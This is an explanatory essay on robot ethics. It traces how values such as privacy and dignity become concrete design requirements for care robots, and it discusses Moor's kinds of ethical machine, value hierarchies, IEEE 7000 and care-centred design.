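# Turning ethical principles into robot design, and the limits of machines that compute ethics

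## Values, design requirements and two ways of putting ethics into a robot

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should design and use robots, how robots should behave, and what, if anything, people owe them. Some of it is philosophy, but much of it is engineering, because a company that promises a robot that "respects privacy" must decide where the camera points, who may see the pictures and how long the robot keeps them. A more ambitious project, also called robot ethics, is to build a machine that works out for itself what is right. People call the products of both "ethical robots", and the two are easy to confuse.

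### Some terms

Take a robot that helps an old man wash and dress in his own flat. A home-care company bought it and sends it round.

A *value* is something that people hold to be worth protecting or promoting, such as privacy. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, starts from a common definition of values as "what is important to people in their lives" but revises it to mean what people have reason to value, whether or not they currently do. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that does not make discrimination a value. Doorn (2021), in *Value-sensitive design practices for frugal innovations*, points out that people who all accept justice as a value may still interpret it differently.

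A *norm* is a general rule about what respecting a value demands, still too broad to build from. For instance: nobody should see the man undressed without his consent. A *design requirement* is a concrete property that someone can check, such as a shutter that covers the camera whenever the robot is in the bathroom. (Getting from the value to the shutter takes several steps, and people can disagree at each of them.)

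A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses the robot or is affected by it. Van de Poel separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect ones, who are affected without interacting with it. The old man is a direct stakeholder, and his neighbour, who is caught on camera when visiting for coffee, is an indirect one. The *owner* is the person or body that bought or controls the robot, here the care company. The *end user* is the person the robot acts for or on, here the man in the bath. The owner and end user of a robot lawnmower are usually the same person, but in care they are often different.

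### Whether a thing can carry a value

All talk of building privacy into a robot assumes that an object can carry a value before anyone uses it. Not everyone accepts that.

The most famous argument in its favour comes from Winner (1986), *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first printed in 1980 about some two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York. Many were very low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses stood twelve feet tall. According to Winner, who relied on a biography, the public-works builder Robert Moses ordered the bridges low to keep out buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who would have ridden them to the beach.

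The story is probably wrong, at least about the bridges. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations the biographer reported, one of them held almost half a century after the event. American parkways excluded buses and trucks in any case, with apparently one exception. Higher bridges would have cost much more, and there were other roads to the beach.

Winner has better examples, in which nobody had to intend harm. During the 1970s disabled people in the United States showed how ordinary buses, buildings and pavements kept them out of public life, which Winner puts down mostly to neglect. Another example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which cost more than $50,000 and so suited only very large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though as far as Winner knows nobody planned this. The case of disabled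 access is the closest to robotics. A team that never tests its speech recognition on people who have had a stroke may well shut them out without wishing them any harm.

The opposing view is the neutrality thesis: technology is neither good nor bad, and only its use is. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds that many people take this for granted and few argue for it. The clearest exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt. Heyndels sets out one of Pitt's arguments as two premises and a conclusion:

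- If artefacts carried moral values, people could identify those values in them empirically.
- People cannot do so. Inspect a bridge and you find steel and concrete.
- Therefore artefacts cannot carry moral values.

Heyndels denies the second premise. A purely physical description of a bridge includes only steel and concrete, but a bridge is also something people made to do a job. We can find out what a thing is for by ordinary investigation, in biology as much as in engineering. For example, we can find out why a city put spikes on its benches without any special faculty for seeing values in metal. Heyndels also objects to Pitt's definition of a value as somebody's *endorsement* of a preferred state of affairs, because a value is what people endorse, not the act of endorsing it. Benches don't endorse anything, so the conclusion follows automatically from Pitt's definition.

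A quicker argument against Pitt's thesis needs only one possible counterexample, because he claims that artefacts *cannot* carry values. Heyndels notes that the counterexample need not even be historical, so Moses's bridges would work as a thought experiment. The logic is sound, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether the robot in this man's flat protects his privacy.

Another of Pitt's arguments, which bears more directly on robots, is that values belong to decisions, where they rank the options and move people to choose among them. A bridge makes no decisions, but Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) reply in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that an artificial agent does. It selects one option from several, which requires a ranking, and Pitt himself located values in such rankings. Pitt could answer, perhaps rightly, that a ranking inside a machine is still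 endorsed only by its designers. An engineer can leave that open and rely on a weaker claim, which Swoboda and Lauwaert think most parties to the debate have in mind, that the design by itself gives good reason to expect results in line with the value. For example, a shutter that closes automatically makes privacy more likely than a line in the manual asking staff to look away. Staff can still tape the shutter open, so the robot should be tested with the people who will use it, and Van de Poel makes such testing part of the design process.

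### Three meanings of "ethics in robotics"

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, published in IRIE's issue *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), Asaro distinguishes three things people might mean by "robot ethics": the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The third includes the question of whether robots could ever have rights.

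Asaro wants one framework for all three, and his opening puzzle shows why they are hard to separate. If two people give a robot conflicting orders, should it obey its owner, the more powerful person, or the one with the more ethical request? Somebody at the manufacturer has to choose the scheme that settles such conflicts, so the question about the robot's ethics becomes one about the designer. Asaro holds designers responsible even when the robot learns its own rules, since somebody designed the learning too. He allows that a robot might one day develop to the point where its makers are no longer responsible for it, as parents are no longer responsible for a grown child. He worries that people will treat robots as moral agents too early, and so escape responsibility for what they do through them.

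He also doubts that agents divide neatly into moral and amoral ones. Children are moral agents to some extent, and the law treats them accordingly. He suggests that robots may move along a similar continuum.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The standard way of marking off points on such a scale comes from Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

*Ethical-impact agents* are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Qatar's robot camel jockeys also qualify because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Moor adds the example of a program with the millennium bug. It compared dates correctly until 2000, with good effects, and wrongly afterwards, with bad ones. The category is so wide that nearly any robot falls into it.

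*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground or another plane is approaching, and cash machines, which check the balance and limit daily withdrawals. The designers of the cash machine had theft in mind when they wrote these safeguards, but the machine has no concept of it. Vice can also be built in, as when a virus makes a home computer send spam.

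*Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says that these machines act *from* ethics, while implicit agents only act *according to* it. His fictional example is Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids them to harm a human or to let one come to harm. Moor is critical of the laws because the first, taken literally, might send a household robot out to roam the world preventing accidents. As a practical example, he imagines a machine that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to decide whom to help first.

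*Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The example is a normal adult human.

Moor thinks researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full agents are too much to hope for, at least for now, and implicit agents are too modest a goal. Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, calls the step from impact to implicit agents relatively small and the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger, with a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still classes most current AI applications, including self-driving cars, as implicit agents, because their good behaviour comes from safety constraints and not from reasoning about values.

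Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He also says that an explicit agent will have general ethical principles "or at least act as if it had" them. The second concession is larger because it lets a machine count as explicit based on its behaviour alone.

### Two tasks

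The implicit and explicit kinds correspond to two different jobs, even though the boundary between them is soft. In *value-informed design*, people decide what a value requires and build the answer into the robot. In *machine ethics*, people try to make a machine that represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose its actions. If they succeed, the machine makes its own moral decisions and is called an *artificial moral agent*.

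Asaro's example of a hospital pharmacy shows the difference between value-informed design and machine ethics. A robot dispenses drugs first come, first served, but when an epidemic arrives and stocks run low, that rule begins to look unjust. Under value-informed design, the hospital might agree on a policy for ranking patients by need and have the engineers program it. Asaro is right that this is no less moral for being mechanical, because the robot enforces the moral view behind the policy, and patients can dispute that view as they would any other hospital rule. Under machine ethics, the hospital might instead install a robot that assesses the patients, weighs their claims and decides who should have the last dose. The first robot can fail because the hospital chose a bad policy or the engineers implemented it badly, whereas the second can fail because it judges badly, and it may be much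 harder to predict when it will.

### Why a robot and not a screen

Both tasks also arise for ordinary software, but they are more pressing for robots, most obviously because robots have bodies. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* compares Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, with a humanoid robot footballer, and notes that Deep Blue "cannot take the money and walk off with it". Physical contact adds to the risk. A lifting robot that misjudges an old man's balance can drop him, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives him poor advice.

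Asaro notes that even a household robot vacuum cleaner can swallow jewellery, frighten pets and trip people, though he thinks these harms are fairly minor. Feeling watched is a subtler problem. Van de Poel mentions that people found Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, intrusive even when it was not recording. A care robot standing in the bathroom may have the same effect even with its camera shutter closed, and no rule about stored images would prevent that.

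The software has changed too. A robot's *planner* chooses its next action or route, and in 2026 many planners are vision-language models: trained models that take in images and text and answer in text. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe how a system turns a language model into an agent by repeatedly giving it observations and treating its output as the next action. They also report that agents behaved more ethically in text-based games when their instructions included moral guidance, a technique called "ethical prompting". Robot developers may be tempted to use this as a shortcut, typing "respect the resident's privacy" into the planner's instructions without writing a norm or a design requirement. The robot will do something in response, but whether it stays out of the bathroom will depend on what the model learned in training about the word "privacy".

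## From a value to a design requirement

A one-line prompt about privacy doesn't specify what privacy requires in the old man's flat. The best-known way to work this out on paper is the *values hierarchy*, which Van de Poel proposed in 2013. It is a tree with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Justifying the links between these levels takes longer than drawing the tree.

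### Housing for hens

Van de Poel uses a henhouse as an example, and *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on one of his lectures, gives the figures. The value is animal welfare, and the norms under it include enough living space for each hen and the provision of laying nests. The requirements derived from the living space norm are at least 450 cm² of floor for each hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check both requirements with a tape measure, but can't check animal welfare itself that way.

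Moving down the tree is called *specification*, which makes a value definite enough to guide a decision in a particular context. The requirement is narrower than the norm because it applies to one kind of housing rather than to hens everywhere, sets a measurable goal, and defines what the builder has to do.

Going up the tree, each item exists *for the sake of* the one above it. The floor area is for the sake of living space, and the living space is for the sake of welfare. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, take over four versions of this relation from Van de Poel, and a care robot could contain all of them:

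- The lower item is a means to the higher one. A shutter is a means of keeping the man's body out of the pictures.
- The lower item is a goal that contributes to the higher one. If nobody outside the care team ever sees the pictures, the man has more privacy, though perhaps not all he wants.
- The lower item enables the higher one without contributing to it directly. A light that shows when the camera is on hides nothing, but it lets him object.
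- The lower item removes an obstacle. Switching off a factory setting that sends pictures to the manufacturer would do this.

Reading upwards is most useful to someone who inherits a requirement without its reasons. Van de Poel has another hierarchy, for fuel made from crops, and one of its lowest boxes contains only the word "non-edible". According to the boxes above it, the crop should be non-edible so that growing it does not push up food prices. This matters for justice between people alive today, which is part of sustainability. An engineer who finds "non-edible" on a list without these reasons may well drop it when an edible crop is cheaper.

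### When a specification is adequate

Van de Poel's test is whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. For the step from value to norm, he requires the norm to be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. Painting a henhouse a cheerful colour, for example, would presumably not be an appropriate response to the value of animal welfare.

The second is harder to meet. An area of 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. Space is plainly appropriate for a hen, but this much may not be sufficient. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage. Van de Poel agreed that what to design is an important moral question, but said that his approach does not cover it. This is a serious gap, because a team can fill in every box for a product that it should not build.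 The European Union has banned conventional battery cages but, as Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021) notes, it still allows "enriched" ones.

None of these steps is a deduction. In a valid deduction the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, and no specific number of square centimetres follows from "a hen should have enough living space". Aizenberg and van den Hoven make the same point about data. In one context, they suggest, stakeholders might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent then becomes an opt-in, so that the system does nothing with people's data until they agree, and confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. In another context these norms may be too weak or irrelevant, and a person can accept that privacy matters and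 still reject the whole scheme without contradiction.

People can also disagree about how to conceive of a value, before they reach the first norm. The Delft Design for Values Institute complains that the tree has no level for this, even though Van de Poel discussed it in the lecture. In an example the institute borrows from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, designers who must build privacy into a hospital's records might let only authorised staff open each field. A critic who thinks of privacy as control over information about oneself would want a system that gives access only to the patient by default. The same problem arises with the welfare of hens. Ethologists tend to think of welfare as the satisfaction of needs that animals have in natural circumstances, but one could also think of it as how the animals feel, and measure their stress.

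The institute calls this a very minor criticism, but it seems more serious, because both hospital systems could satisfy the norm "no unauthorised access" and still differ in who authorises access.

Van de Poel suggested another use for the tree, one that the objection does not rule out. Each stakeholder can draw a tree, and the team can compare them to see where the stakeholders actually disagree. Two people who seem to be arguing about a number may find that they understand privacy differently, or that they agree about privacy but disagree about how much safety to give up for it.

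### A robot in the bathroom

Suppose that the old man, the care company and the engineers agree on one norm under privacy: the robot records only what its task needs. The task is to help him wash. They write down three requirements:

1. In the bathroom the robot uses a depth sensor, which measures how far away each surface is and takes no ordinary picture.
2. A physical shutter covers the colour camera whenever the robot is in the bathroom.
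3. The robot deletes all bathroom data within ten minutes of the end of the wash.

The norm looks appropriate but is not sufficient, since a robot could record only what it needs and then show the recording to the wrong person. The team will need at least one more norm, about who may see the recordings.

The depth sensor seems a reasonable application of the norm, because the robot needs the position of the man's arm but not his appearance. The sensor still captures the outline of his naked body. It may also record too little. A human carer washing him can notice a red patch on his heel before it becomes a pressure sore, but a depth sensor cannot detect colour. If watching for sores is part of the task, the same norm allows a colour camera, and the first requirement is wrong. The right requirement therefore depends on what the team includes in the "task", which the norm does not define.

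Unlike with a software setting, the man can see that the shutter is closed and does not have to trust anyone's code. But the shutter does not stop the microphone from picking up sound. It also depends on the robot correctly identifying which room it is in, so a robot that has lost track of its location might leave the camera uncovered where it should be covered. A better requirement would be that the shutter stays closed by default and opens only in rooms on a list.

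The deletion time fails the test as it stands, because it is about *keeping* data and the norm is about *recording* them. A robot that filmed everything in colour and deleted the footage after ten minutes would meet the third requirement but break the norm. Asking what the deletion is for the sake of reveals a missing second norm, that the robot should keep data only as long as the task needs. Even then, nobody can derive ten minutes from that norm. If the robot drops the man, he may want the recording a week later, when the company's account of the accident differs from his.

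The design requirements also depend on how privacy is understood. Van de Poel contrasts privacy as secrecy, which means collecting no personal information, with privacy as informed consent. Secrecy might rule out the depth sensor too, along with most robots that could do the job. Consent would let the man choose the colour camera if he would rather have someone look out for sores. If privacy is control over information about oneself, as Nissenbaum's critic holds, then he should control the shutter, not the care company.

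A robot that meets every requirement may still not make the person it cares for better off. Someone at the Delft lecture brought up efficient light bulbs, which saved less energy than expected because people installed more lamps. Similarly, a robot that a company can advertise as private could be sent into more bathrooms, including those of people who would rather have kept their human carer.

### What a company has to write down

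A team can draw a hierarchy and forget it by the next release. IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, turns the exercise into company procedure. *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), published in *Technology and Society*, is a history of the standard by Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the project and wrote the first draft. The work took five years, and 154 experts were involved at some point. The 79-page standard has no list of values for companies to adopt. It defines "ethical" as compatible with the ethical values of the communities where people will use the product.

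The standard has four main processes and a fifth that runs alongside them. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) explain the method behind the standard in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* and try it on a telemedicine start-up, whose patients would talk to a doctor by video and get a referral to a highly rated specialist.

*Concept of operations and context exploration* comes first. The team describes what the system will do, who its stakeholders are and where it will operate. It also records which data pass between which parts and whose data they are. The description has to include partner companies, because deleting the data from the old man's robot after ten minutes achieves little if a cloud provider keeps a copy. Spiekermann and Winkler show why context matters through the example of a household robot programmed always to tell the truth. It opens the door to the police of an oppressive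 regime and tells them where the family is hiding a dissident.

In the next phase, *value elicitation and prioritisation*, stakeholders answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy. What good and bad consequences could the system have? What might its widespread use do to people's characters? Which of these values would they want to protect as if by universal law? A fourth question draws on the ethical tradition of the region where the system will operate, though the start-up's stakeholders answered only the first three. The start-up's business plan had listed 12 values, while the stakeholders came up with 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. The question about consequences produced the most ideas. The most original ones came from the question about character, such as the concern that doctors who rate one another might become greedy and dishonest. A "value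 expert" spent several days sorting these ideas into 14 groups, and the chief executive then ranked equality first. The record of this phase is a ranked set of values, with the concerns that belong under each.

In *ethical value requirements identification*, the team turns the ranked values into requirements. Equality at the start-up meant, among other things, that doctors should not give uninsured patients worse care. One possible requirement is that the doctor's screen does not show whether a patient has insurance, which is as concrete as the figure of 450 cm². The step produces a list that links each requirement to a value.

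In *risk-based design*, the company works out what could still go wrong with each value and which technical or organisational measure would prevent it, then records each threat with its measure. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a quick version for low risks and a slower one with more documentation and stakeholders. Alongside all four, *transparency management* keeps this information so that the company can show others what it decided and why.

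These records would let the old man's daughter, or a regulator, find out why the deletion time is ten minutes, but the reasoning recorded could still be wrong. The value expert at the start-up chose the core values by counting how often people mentioned them, although Spiekermann and Winkler warn that this can miss more essential values and tell experts to trust their own judgement. Letting company leaders decide the final ranking is also awkward, since they have the most to gain from a convenient order. Under the method, they should support only values that they would want as universal principles and would endorse in public, which may restrain some of them. Spiekermann and Winkler believe that values, like geometric principles, exist independently of anyone's opinion, so they would consider a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated mistaken, but companies can follow the procedure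 without sharing that belief.

BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, whose current edition dates from 2023, starts from possible harms. It is a guide to ethical hazard analysis, in which the designer looks for ways a robot could do ethical harm, such as deceiving people or making them depend on it, then judges how serious each risk is and reduces it, much as a safety engineer deals with a sharp edge. Spiekermann and Winkler want to look for benefits as well as harms, and their start-up shows what a search for harms alone might miss. Telemedicine puts patients' data at risk, but it also lets shy patients ask about embarrassing problems from home. Similarly, a designer doing a hazard analysis would certainly notice the camera in the bathroom, but might not notice that some people would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger.

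Both standards end with written requirements. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes further, into the running software. It breaks each value-based goal into tasks, with conditions that must hold before a task starts or events that trigger it. One of its worked specifications covers consent to taking vital signs. This form suits a rule like "no measurement without consent", because the robot can check for consent before each measurement. A requirement like "Do not make him feel watched" is much harder to write this way.

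### Taking the values from care itself

These procedures need values to start from, and people disagree about where to get them. Van de Poel considers five possible sources: the designers, the stakeholders, a moral theory, an authoritative list such as the one from the European Union's expert group on AI, and an AI system that elicits values from people. He finds each unsatisfactory on its own. Stakeholders, for example, disagree with one another and can miss values that matter. Aizenberg and van den Hoven begin with dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, the four values behind the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

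Value sensitive design, the family of methods to which most of this work belongs, has faced the criticism that it does not say which values count. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, replies with a version for robots called Care Centered Value Sensitive Design. It takes its values from care ethics, a tradition that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities and not from a single rule or the sum of consequences. The details come from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages and gives each of them a moral element:

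- *Caring about* is recognising that someone needs care. It calls for attentiveness.
- *Caring for* is taking on the job of meeting the need, which calls for responsibility.
- *Care giving* is the physical work, and it calls for competence.
- *Care receiving* is finding out whether the care met the need. Its element is reciprocity, or responsiveness: the person cared for answers, and the carer takes notice.

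The values are supposed to be visible in what carers do. Van Wynsberghe's *Understanding the complexity of care in context* gives the example of a bed bath. The nurse draws a curtain round the bed to give the patient privacy. She chats to him, which prepares him and builds trust, and her competence shows in the temperature of the water and the force of her hands. A patient who trusts the nurse is later more likely to take his medicine and be honest about his symptoms.

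An analysis has six steps. The researcher visits the place and describes the practice, then works out how the four elements appear in it and who is responsible for what. The third step is to describe the robot, or an imagined one if nobody has built it yet. The researcher then describes the practice again with the robot in it, compares the two descriptions, and makes recommendations about the robot's design or use. The first description should show the practice as it really happens rather than an ideal, since the existing care may be poor and a robot might improve it.

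Van Wynsberghe limits the method to care practices, which must respond to someone's need and involve both the giver and the receiver of care intentionally. In her view, a cow that walks up to a milking robot meets the second condition because it acts to get relief, but a baby or a patient in a coma does not, because neither can knowingly tell the carer whether the care is working. She insists that they need and deserve care, but under her conditions the method should not be used for a robot that washes them, even though they are the people least able to object to a bad one. It would be better to drop the second condition, or to let someone who knows the patient respond on the patient's behalf.

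### Three ways to lift a patient

Her best-known comparison concerns lifting a nursing-home resident out of bed. The starting point is the mechanical lift that many homes already have. A nurse works it by remote control and lowers the resident into a chair. She is in the room but does not touch him, and they cannot make eye contact, because he is high in the air and she is watching the remote. The first alternative is RI-MAN, a Japanese robot that lifts people autonomously. The second is HAL, an exoskeleton that the nurse wears, which takes part of the weight while she does the lifting. Van Wynsberghe asks where each of Tronto's elements ends up:

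| | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Nurse, but divided between resident and remote control | Robot | Nurse and resident |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift | Robot | Nurse and exoskeleton |
| Competence | Lift has the right angle and speed, but no social skill | Robot | Nurse and exoskeleton |
| Reciprocity | Nurse, who judges whether and when the lift is complete | Robot | Nurse and resident |

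She judges HAL ethically sound in hospitals and nursing homes, where residents and carers need to build trust. With RI-MAN, the resident learns to trust a machine, and she wonders whether he will later trust the human carer. RI-MAN may be the better choice at home.

The comparison clearly shows that two robots with the same job can have very different effects on care. It also shows that the ordinary lift is not an ideal standard, since it has already removed touch and eye contact. The comparison is weaker as evidence because nobody measured trust, so the claim that being lifted by RI-MAN would make a resident trust nurses less is only a reasonable guess.

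Researchers have mostly measured the strain on carers. *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, a preliminary study without randomisation, found that care robots significantly reduced carers' pain when they moved, fed or toileted people. Those tasks took longer, though the carers had only one day to get used to the machines. A longer transfer could mean more time for conversation or more time in a sling, and timing the task doesn't show which. A nurse with a bad back may also give less attentive care. Van Wynsberghe counts carers' needs in HAL's favour, but her table of elements has no row for them.

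### Whether a robot suits the task at all

The values hierarchy starts after somebody has decided to build a robot. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) offer a test for that decision, which they call the nature-of-activities approach. An activity is *goal-directed* if its main point is a result outside the activity, as with driving to work. It is *practice-oriented* if its main point is in doing it, as with reading a novel for pleasure. Many activities are both, so one has to identify which parts are goal-directed and which are practice-oriented. Roughly, a robot may take over the goal-directed parts as long as it leaves the practice-oriented parts to people.

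Their clearest case is collecting urine samples from children on chemotherapy for a laboratory to test for toxins. Nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing, and the toxins can pass through skin. The nurse's attention to the child is practice-oriented, but fetching the sample is goal-directed, and the two can be physically separated. So Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe sketch a robot called the "wee-bot". It drives itself to the child's room and waits for the nurse to confirm that she is there. It then takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin without touching the child, comes back out, and checks for the nurse again. She decides whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it test the sample itself, and she remains responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

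The confirmation step is a design requirement in the full sense because it serves a norm, that a nurse answers for the sample, and that norm serves the value of responsibility. But the step is easy to complete without serving its purpose. A busy nurse can confirm by pressing a button outside the bathroom door without even looking at the child.

Lifting is harder to divide, because the transport and the care happen in the same thirty seconds. The nurse has to move the patient at a safe angle, speed and force, while also looking him in the eye, checking how he is and earning his trust. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept both descriptions of lifting, as transport and as care, as legitimate. A person may reasonably prefer a machine if he only wants to get to the toilet, or refuse one if he values the contact. In such cases they would leave the choice to the person, with tighter limits in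 a nursing home than in a private house.

This seems right, but then the test doesn't settle the case people argue about most, though it helps them see that they disagree about the purpose of lifting. Patients must also have a real choice. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe worry that once institutions have bought the machines, economic pressure will lead them to use the machines regardless of what patients prefer, and they call for political and economic conditions that keep human help available.

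### Whether the methods work

There are many of these methods but little evidence about them. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, published in 2024, describes Care Centered Value Sensitive Design as widely acclaimed but reports that no empirical study is known to have followed it. Designers cited it as related work but used other approaches.

In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft, Landuyt (2026) tried to find out why by using the method inside a commercial robotics company. He argues that engineers have good intentions but lack tools for turning a value such as "attentiveness" into code. The project was a navigation module meant to make Tiago, a wheeled robot, move considerately around people. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups meant different things by the same care values, so Landuyt built a version of the values hierarchy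 that leads from care values to technical constraints.

He also found a gap in the method. Its six steps go from describing the robot to describing the practice with the robot in it, and skip the months in between, when engineers build the robot and many of the ethical choices happen. A planner like the one he used gives each possible path a penalty and favours paths with low penalties, so somebody has to set weights that determine, for example, how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to stay another half-metre away from a woman with a walking frame. If nobody discusses these weights, which Landuyt calls the "magic numbers" of ethics, the robot uses whatever values the engineer first entered.

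In the last phase, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared the robot's behaviours. They judged identical behaviour differently in different care settings, which supports the view that the specification of "considerate movement" depends on context. The engineers who took part said that the tools helped them turn their tacit knowledge into a formal process. This is encouraging, but the engineers were colleagues on the project, and no second team built the same module without the tools.

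That last weakness affects the whole field. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, counts more than 18 frameworks for bringing values into design and notes that nobody has compared them by developing the same software in parallel. Their supporters rely on case studies, including the telemedicine study he worked on. A case study can show that a team finished the procedure and found 467 things to think about, but not what the team would have found with a different procedure or by talking to a nurse for an afternoon.

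Winkler avoids this problem by comparing requirements instead of finished products. In his experiment, participants wrote system requirements after working from goals, user requirements, or values in the IEEE 7000 sense. Those who started from values wrote fewer functional requirements than those who started from goals (p = .005) or user requirements (p = .008). The starting point therefore affects what people write, but nobody has run a trial with two robots to find out whether the old man would notice any difference in his bathroom.

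## What dignity asks of a robot's design

A care company that puts "dignity" at the top of its values hierarchy has a harder job than one that starts with privacy, because people use the word in several senses. Campaigners for assisted suicide ask for death with dignity, while their opponents appeal to the dignity of human life. People say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that nobody can take a person's dignity away. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that the word means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, so medicine could do without it. *Robots and Human Dignity* (Sharkey, 2014) collects these puzzles and finds that many disappear once we separate the senses of the word.

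### What the word can mean

*Inviolable dignity* is the worth that every human being has, whatever they do and however others treat them. No robot can reduce this worth, but Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) argue in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* that it still matters for design because it creates demands that people can meet or fail to meet. Breaking a negative demand, such as not harming someone, *violates* dignity, and failing to meet a positive one, such as helping with their needs, *neglects* it. A robot probably has no duties, but a washing robot ought not to hurt the person in the bath, in the same sense that a chair ought not to collapse. People, including the robot's engineers, sellers, owners and users, are responsible for making sure it does not.

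Safety tests mostly check for violations, so they can miss a robot's failure to provide care. For example, a robot left switched off violates nobody's dignity, but it also leaves the man it should have washed unwashed.

*Dignity as recognition* concerns how people meet these demands towards one another. Laitinen and colleagues pick out three things to recognise in a person: he is vulnerable and has needs, he acts and decides for himself, and he has thoughts and feelings. A robot that washes the old man gently but ignores everything he says would serve only his needs.

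The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt describes three kinds of dignity that a person can gain or lose. *Dignity of merit* comes from rank or achievement. *Dignity of moral stature* comes from living by one's own values. *Dignity of identity* is the self-respect of someone with a history, a future and relationships. Other people, illness and old age can all damage it. Sharkey thinks dignity of identity matters most for care robots. She also uses *comportment dignity*, which means looking and behaving as society expects of a well-mannered adult. A robot could damage it by carrying someone like a baby.

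*The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021) defines *social dignity* as all forms of dignity that depend on other people. It divides social dignity into dignity-of-self, which is self-respect, and dignity-in-relation, which is the respect others show. People sometimes have to be alone to keep their dignity-of-self, for example when they use the bathroom.

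Martha Nussbaum's capability approach holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires at least a minimum level of ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; contact with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A capability is a real opportunity, which a person may decline. For example, someone who is fasting goes without food but, unlike someone who is starving, could eat.

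For a robot that lifts, washes and feeds an old woman, these conceptions lead to different design choices:

| Conception | What designers must rule out | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Inviolable worth | Rougher handling of people who cannot notice or complain | The same limits on force and exposure for everyone |
| Merit | Calling a retired judge "sweetie" | The form of address she chose |
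| Moral stature | Serving food that her religion forbids | A record of the rules she lives by |
| Identity and comportment | Moving her without asking, or carrying her like a baby | A request before each move, and knowledge of her habits |
| Social dignity | An unwanted onlooker in the bathroom | A way to wash without another person there |
| Recognition | Carrying on regardless of what she says | A way to object that changes what happens, and people who know her |
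| Capabilities | Leaving her below the minimum in one area because she gains in another | A check of all ten areas |

The rows can conflict. A designer might take the nurse out of the bathroom to protect the woman's social dignity, but the nurse may be the only person who gives her any recognition that day.

### Dignity as a floor

Sharkey prefers the capability approach because it is more specific than the other accounts, and she uses its list of capabilities to assess three types of robot. An exoskeleton or a small self-driving vehicle lets a frail person move about, which comes under bodily integrity, and also see friends or go to a concert. A monitoring robot may protect health and make video calls easier, but relatives who can call may visit less. Companion robots offer play and something to be attached to. The list also applies to carers, who benefit if a machine takes over heavy lifting.

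Sharkey acknowledges gaps in Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Privacy comes up in every report on dignity in care, but the list does not mention it, so Sharkey derives it from the part of affiliation that concerns self-respect. The list includes little about how humiliation feels. It gives capabilities equal weight, although some, such as the right to seek work, matter less late in life. It also does not distinguish real company from simulated company, perhaps because Nussbaum was not thinking about robots.

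Nussbaum says that a gain in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. This creates a difficulty for anyone designing a robot that limits where a person with dementia can go so that she can stay in her own home. Sharkey finds some help in the work of Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who look for *fertile functionings*, which lead to other capabilities, as mobility does, and *corrosive disadvantages*, which destroy other capabilities, as humiliation may. Nussbaum accepts that addressing these can take priority when every choice is tragic, so an engineer with a limited budget has some reason to work on mobility first.

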